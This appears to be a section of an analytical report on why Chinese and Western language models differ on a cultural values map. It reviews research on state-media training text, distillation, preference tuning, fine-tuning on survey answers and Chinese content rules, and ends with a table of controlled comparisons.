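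If Talkie's text was mostly English, as its choice of nationality suggests, then English text doesn't by itself produce self-expressive answers. Those answers would have to come from recent English text or from something that happens after pre-training. Comparing Talkie with the frontier models doesn't separate these two explanations, because Talkie probably also differs from them in size and tuning. The age of the text also wouldn't explain much of the difference between Chinese and Western models, because their developers mostly use text from the same period.

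### State media and answers in 38 languages

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence on training text. The study tested whether a government's control of its country's media affects models through their training text, including models that the government doesn't regulate.

They first searched for Chinese state writing in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. They compared its Chinese documents with 530,694 newspaper articles based on central government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long sequences of words with these articles, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came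 from a known government or news site, so most of the state's wording had reached the collection through other websites.

The share was much higher in political text. Between 3 and 24 percent of documents that mentioned particular leaders or institutions matched, while documents about football and the weather matched at close to the overall rate. The rate for text about religion, family or sex may be closer to that for football than to that for politics, but the researchers didn't report it.

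To test whether such text changes a model, Waight and colleagues continued pre-training the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on Chinese documents. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted articles in state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and a third on a random sample of other Chinese web text. They then gave all three standard tuning in English, asked each 144 questions about China, and compared its answers with those of a copy trained without the extra Chinese text.

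After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80 percent of the time in Chinese. Training on the other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on ordinary web text both answered that it is. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles denied it and called China a democracy.

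The effect survived the later tuning in English, so post-training doesn't necessarily erase what a model learned from its training text. It was strongest in Chinese and carried over to Japanese and, less strongly, Korean, which share some characters or word pieces with Chinese. The 80 percent figure counts how often one answer was more favourable than another, so a small but consistent change could produce the same figure as a large one.

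The researchers then looked for the same pattern in commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions about China in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50 percent, as expected by chance. When another language model judged the answers, the figures for questions about China were 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 percent for GPT-4o, 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus.

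These are American models, which Chinese regulators don't control. So if Qwen or DeepSeek praises the Chinese government more in Chinese than in English, that alone is not evidence of political tuning, because training on Chinese text could have the same effect.

The last of the six studies extended the comparison to 37 countries that each have a language spoken mostly within their borders. The researchers put about 134 questions per country to OpenAI and Anthropic models, both in that language and in English. The less free a country's media, the more the answers in its own language favoured its government compared with the English answers. In the countries with the freest media, the answers in the local language were about as favourable as the English ones or slightly less so. This finding is correlational, and people in countries with controlled media may also write more favourably about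 their governments of their own accord. The experiment with Llama 2 makes the researchers' explanation more plausible, but they don't know how closely it resembles the training of commercial models. They repeated three of the six studies on newer models and replicated the results.

State media may be an even larger part of the text in smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collects 118 million state media articles from existing training sets and finds that state media makes up 17.8 percent of the web text in Uyghur. The study also gave models state media articles before asking them about territorial disputes. The answers shifted towards the claims of the country the articles came from, most strongly when the articles were in English. The experiment tested the effect of articles supplied with the question, not of training data, but it suggests that testing only in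 English wouldn't remove the influence of state media.

None of this research used the survey questions behind the map. If models that favour a government also express more national pride and more respect for authority, training on state media would move a model towards the traditional end of the traditional–secular axis, away from the Chinese public.

### Imitation of Western models

Developers can improve a model cheaply through distillation, which means training it to reproduce a stronger model's answers. In January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. The accusation was about copying abilities, and it doesn't establish that DeepSeek's answers about values came from GPT.

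A model could still pick up values along with abilities. An answer to a request for family advice contains a view of what a son owes his parents, as well as grammar and reasoning. A model that learns to reproduce thousands of such answers also learns the view, even if nobody chose the examples for their values. Copying can also happen by accident, because the web now contains a great deal of chatbot text. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek filters out web pages generated automatically in batches, to avoid the loss of quality that can follow when models learn from machine-written text. A single fluent answer that a user pasted into a forum could still get through.

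The models' known positions give this explanation mixed support. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o are almost at the same point on The Economist's chart, as expected if one had learned from the other. But on Nguyen and Ahmad's map, Qwen2.5-3B is 4.21 units from GPT-4o, so copying GPT-4o can't be the main influence on every Chinese model. Haslett and colleagues also found that Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did, whereas simple copying should produce roughly equal ratings.

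A near match between two models doesn't prove imitation, since both may have learned from the same web pages. A better test would be to train one copy of an untuned model on GPT's answers and another copy on answers by people in China, then test both on the ten map items.

### What tuning rewards

Developers commonly tune a model by asking people to compare its answers. A second program learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the developer adjusts the model so its answers get higher predicted ratings. Developers usually ask for answers that are helpful, meaning they do what the user wants, and harmless, which includes not insulting or endangering people.

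These aims could easily produce a model on the right-hand, self-expression side of the map. An answer that condemns gay people is likely to count as harmful, and one that supports a user's own plans is likely to count as helpful. The aims give no obvious direction on religion, since an answer about God can respect believers without being devout. If tuning worked this way in every country, models should agree on self-expression and differ on the secular axis, which is roughly what the published positions show. Other causes could produce the same pattern, so this is only an inference.

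Where the raters come from may also influence a model's position. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) argue in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* that raters from mostly Western countries will reward Western answers. This could explain the position of American models. It is a weaker explanation for Chinese models, whose developers presumably employ many Chinese raters, unless people in both countries want much the same manner from a chatbot.

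The cleanest way to measure the effect of tuning is to compare a base model, which has only had pre-training, with its tuned version. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite such a comparison by Rozado, who gave political orientation tests to both kinds of model. Most of the tuned models leaned left, while the base models were fairly neutral. At first sight, post-training seems to be the main source of a model's political views.

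Neutral scores from a base model are hard to interpret, however. A base model has not been trained to follow instructions, so some of its answers may be close to random, and random answers average out near the middle of most political tests. Tuning may therefore have created the left-wing views, or it may have enabled the model to express views it had already absorbed from its training text. The scores fit both explanations equally well. Political tests also include few of the questions used for the map, and no known study has placed both a Chinese base model and its tuned version on it.

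Developers can also tune a model with written principles. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, also cited by Czolgowski and Iyasele, members of the public supplied the principles. The resulting model showed less social bias on nine dimensions, and its score on a general knowledge test changed by at most 0.1 percent. The bias test didn't measure whether the model's values moved closer to those of any country's public.

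### Fine-tuning on survey answers

If tuning can set a model's position, training a model on Chinese people's survey answers should move it towards China's position on the map. Two experiments have tested this, with very different results.

Czolgowski and Iyasele published their study in September 2026. They tested three models, Google's Gemma3-12B, the Polish model Bielik-11B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, on one of the map's items, the importance of God. Each model answered 100 times as each of 63 types of person from China, Slovakia and the United States, defined by sex, age and education. They used Slovakia in place of Poland, which has no data in the latest survey wave.

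They compared the answers with those of real people using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to shift the model's answers along the scale to match the human ones. On a scale from 1 to 10 the formula is:

- distance = (1/9) × the sum, for k from 1 to 9, of |share of people answering k or less − share of model answers at k or less|

If everyone in a group answered 1 and the model always answered 7, the distance would be 6/9, or 0.67.

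| Model | Distance from people in China | From people in Slovakia | From people in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

Qwen, the Chinese model, was the worst of the three models at answering as a Chinese person. People in China rate the importance of God at 2.8 out of 10 on average, but Qwen mostly answered 7 or 8 in that role. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that raters found dismissive answers about God inappropriate, so tuning suppressed such answers. This remains a guess, because the researchers had no access to the ratings and didn't test Qwen's base version. Qwen was also about a third of the size of the other two models.

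The researchers then fine-tuned Bielik on survey answers from the five American groups it had matched worst, and Qwen on answers from the five Chinese groups it had matched worst. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The training examples contained no questions about religion, so the test showed whether training on a group's other views would improve the model's answer about God.

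| Model and training answers | Group it answered for | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik, American | The five groups used in training | −16.8% |
| Bielik, American | All Chinese groups | +50.2% |
| Bielik, American | All Slovak groups | −10.4% |
| Qwen, Chinese | The five groups used in training | +13.9% |
| Qwen, Chinese | Other Chinese groups | +27.6% |
| Qwen, Chinese | All American groups | −13.5% |

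Bielik improved for all five of its training groups. After training on Chinese answers, the Chinese model Qwen matched the Chinese public less closely for four of its five groups, although the average change wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

Czolgowski and Iyasele interpret Bielik's improvement as cultural learning, but Bielik and Qwen may simply have learned to choose higher numbers, since their training examples were numerical answers to questions with different scales. Bielik's answers about God moved up the scale for nearly everyone, which made them more accurate for religious Americans and less accurate for secular Chinese people. Qwen's answers for its Chinese groups also moved up, even though its training answers came from a secular public and Bielik's came from a religious one.

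The shifts were also small on the scale of the map. Qwen's five training groups changed by an average of 0.082, or about 0.7 points on the ten-point question about God. This is 0.22 standard deviations, using a standard deviation of 3.3, roughly that of the Slovak respondents. The question is one of five items on the secular axis, so the model would move down by less than 0.05 units if the items were weighted equally. Countries lie within about 0.70 units of zero on that equally weighted axis. The experiment left out the other nine items, so it can't give the model's actual position.

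In *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (June 2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues at Peking University used all ten items and a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. They described eight versions of the model, which they call regional cultural agents. Each learned from the survey answers of one country: China, the United States, Denmark, Spain, Russia, Mexico, Thailand or Iraq.

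Their training data preserved the disagreement within each country. If 30 percent of a population trusts other people and 70 percent is careful, ten training examples on that question would include three trusting answers and seven careful ones. Czolgowski and Iyasele, by contrast, used only each group's most common answer. A language model rewrote every survey answer as a few paragraphs of argument, and a separate check confirmed that the text still expressed the original value. This produced about 150,000 examples.

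On the team's cultural map, the agents' positions reflect the differences between the eight countries. The map plots the agents as points alongside real populations but doesn't include Llama before tuning. It therefore supports the claim that tuning can place a model near a chosen country, but it can't be used to estimate how far the model moved. Llama learned each country's views from answers that another model had rewritten, which also shows how imitation could pass on values.

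The team trained the agents on every question in the survey, apparently including the ten map items, so the agents could do well on the test by remembering the answers. Their results on Hofstede's survey suggest that the learning was narrow. The Chinese agent scored 63.75 for individualism and the American agent 50.00, although the United States is the more individualist country in Hofstede's data. The Danish agent scored lowest of the eight, at −13.30. Problems with Hofstede's scale may partly explain these results, since it performed badly when Gerlach and Eriksson tried it on people.

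The team next had pairs of agents negotiate over contested questions, such as whether leaders should criticise another country's immigration policy. They then tuned the agents again on pairs of answers in which the compromise was the preferred answer. This second round of tuning brought the agents closer together on the map and moved them towards the traditional end of the traditional–secular axis, which shows that tuning can also move a model down the map.

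In debates without this procedure, the agents drifted towards the American position. Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute the drift to a strong bias from pre-training. But they started from a version of Llama that Meta had already tuned, and that tuning could explain the drift just as well.

The content of tuning examples may matter more than their language. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite an experiment by Jinnai in which a model learned Japanese moral norms better from English-language examples of those norms than from Japanese-language examples of Western norms. If the same is true for China, tuning a model in Chinese would not be enough to give it Chinese values.

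### China's content rules

The Chinese government requires models made in China to embed socialist values, as Haslett and colleagues note, citing rules the Cyberspace Administration of China issued in 2023. The twelve official "core socialist values" are prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness.

Of China's twelve core socialist values, only patriotism clearly corresponds to an item on the map, national pride. Harmony could encourage respect for authority and a preference for order. Democracy and freedom, taken literally, favour the choices opposed to order on the post-materialist index. None of the twelve concerns God, abortion, homosexuality or happiness. A model could comply with all twelve and still give very self-expressive answers on most of the items that determine its place on the horizontal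 axis.

The rules could also leave a model without a position on the map by encouraging it to refuse questions, but all four Chinese models that Nguyen and Ahmad tested could be placed.

State policy doesn't affect all models equally, even within one company. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek R1 censors and put them to DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had used to make R1. V3 censored about 13 percent of them. Both models were developed under the same government and share much of their training text, so the difference probably arose in later training. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the researchers chose prompts that R1 censors. Prompts that V3 censors might have made R1 look more open.

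National policy also can't explain the wide gap on the map between Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, both made by Alibaba. Model size is a more likely reason. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a study by Liu, Kaneko and Chu in which the answers of Qwen2.5 models became steadily more like those of survey respondents as size increased from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

State policy could still affect answers to particular items. Comparing a developer's Chinese and international versions of the same model would be a good test, especially on the items about citizens and the state. Differences between a model's answers in different languages are weaker evidence. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that when R1 was asked how to receive blessings from elders, it described several cultures' customs in English but only Chinese ones in Chinese. The paper calls this analysis anecdotal, and R1 may simply have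 been giving Chinese speakers the etiquette most useful to them.

### Comparisons that hold one cause fixed

Each comparison below keeps the developer or the starting model the same. The comparisons that change only the training text or only the tuning come closest to isolating a cause, but most of them use few or none of the survey questions used to build the map.

| Comparison | Main change | Result | Map items |
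|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B | Size | 4.82 units apart | All ten |
| DeepSeek R1 and V4 Flash | Model generation | Opposite ends of the secular axis | Chart only |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Later training | V3 censored about 13% of the prompts that R1 censored | None |
| Base and tuned models (Rozado) | Post-training | Base models fairly neutral, most tuned models left-leaning | Political tests |
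| GPT-4o in Chinese and English | Prompt language | Chinese answers more favourable to China in 84% of comparisons | None |
| Llama 2 with and without scripted Chinese news | Training text | More favourable to China's government almost 80% of the time | None |
| Bielik-11B before and after tuning on American answers | Fine-tuning | 16.8% closer to the American groups used in training | God |
| Qwen3-4B before and after tuning on Chinese answers | Fine-tuning | 13.9% further from the Chinese groups used in training, not significant | God |
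| Regional agents before and after tuning on compromises | Fine-tuning | Closer together and more traditional | All ten, chart only |
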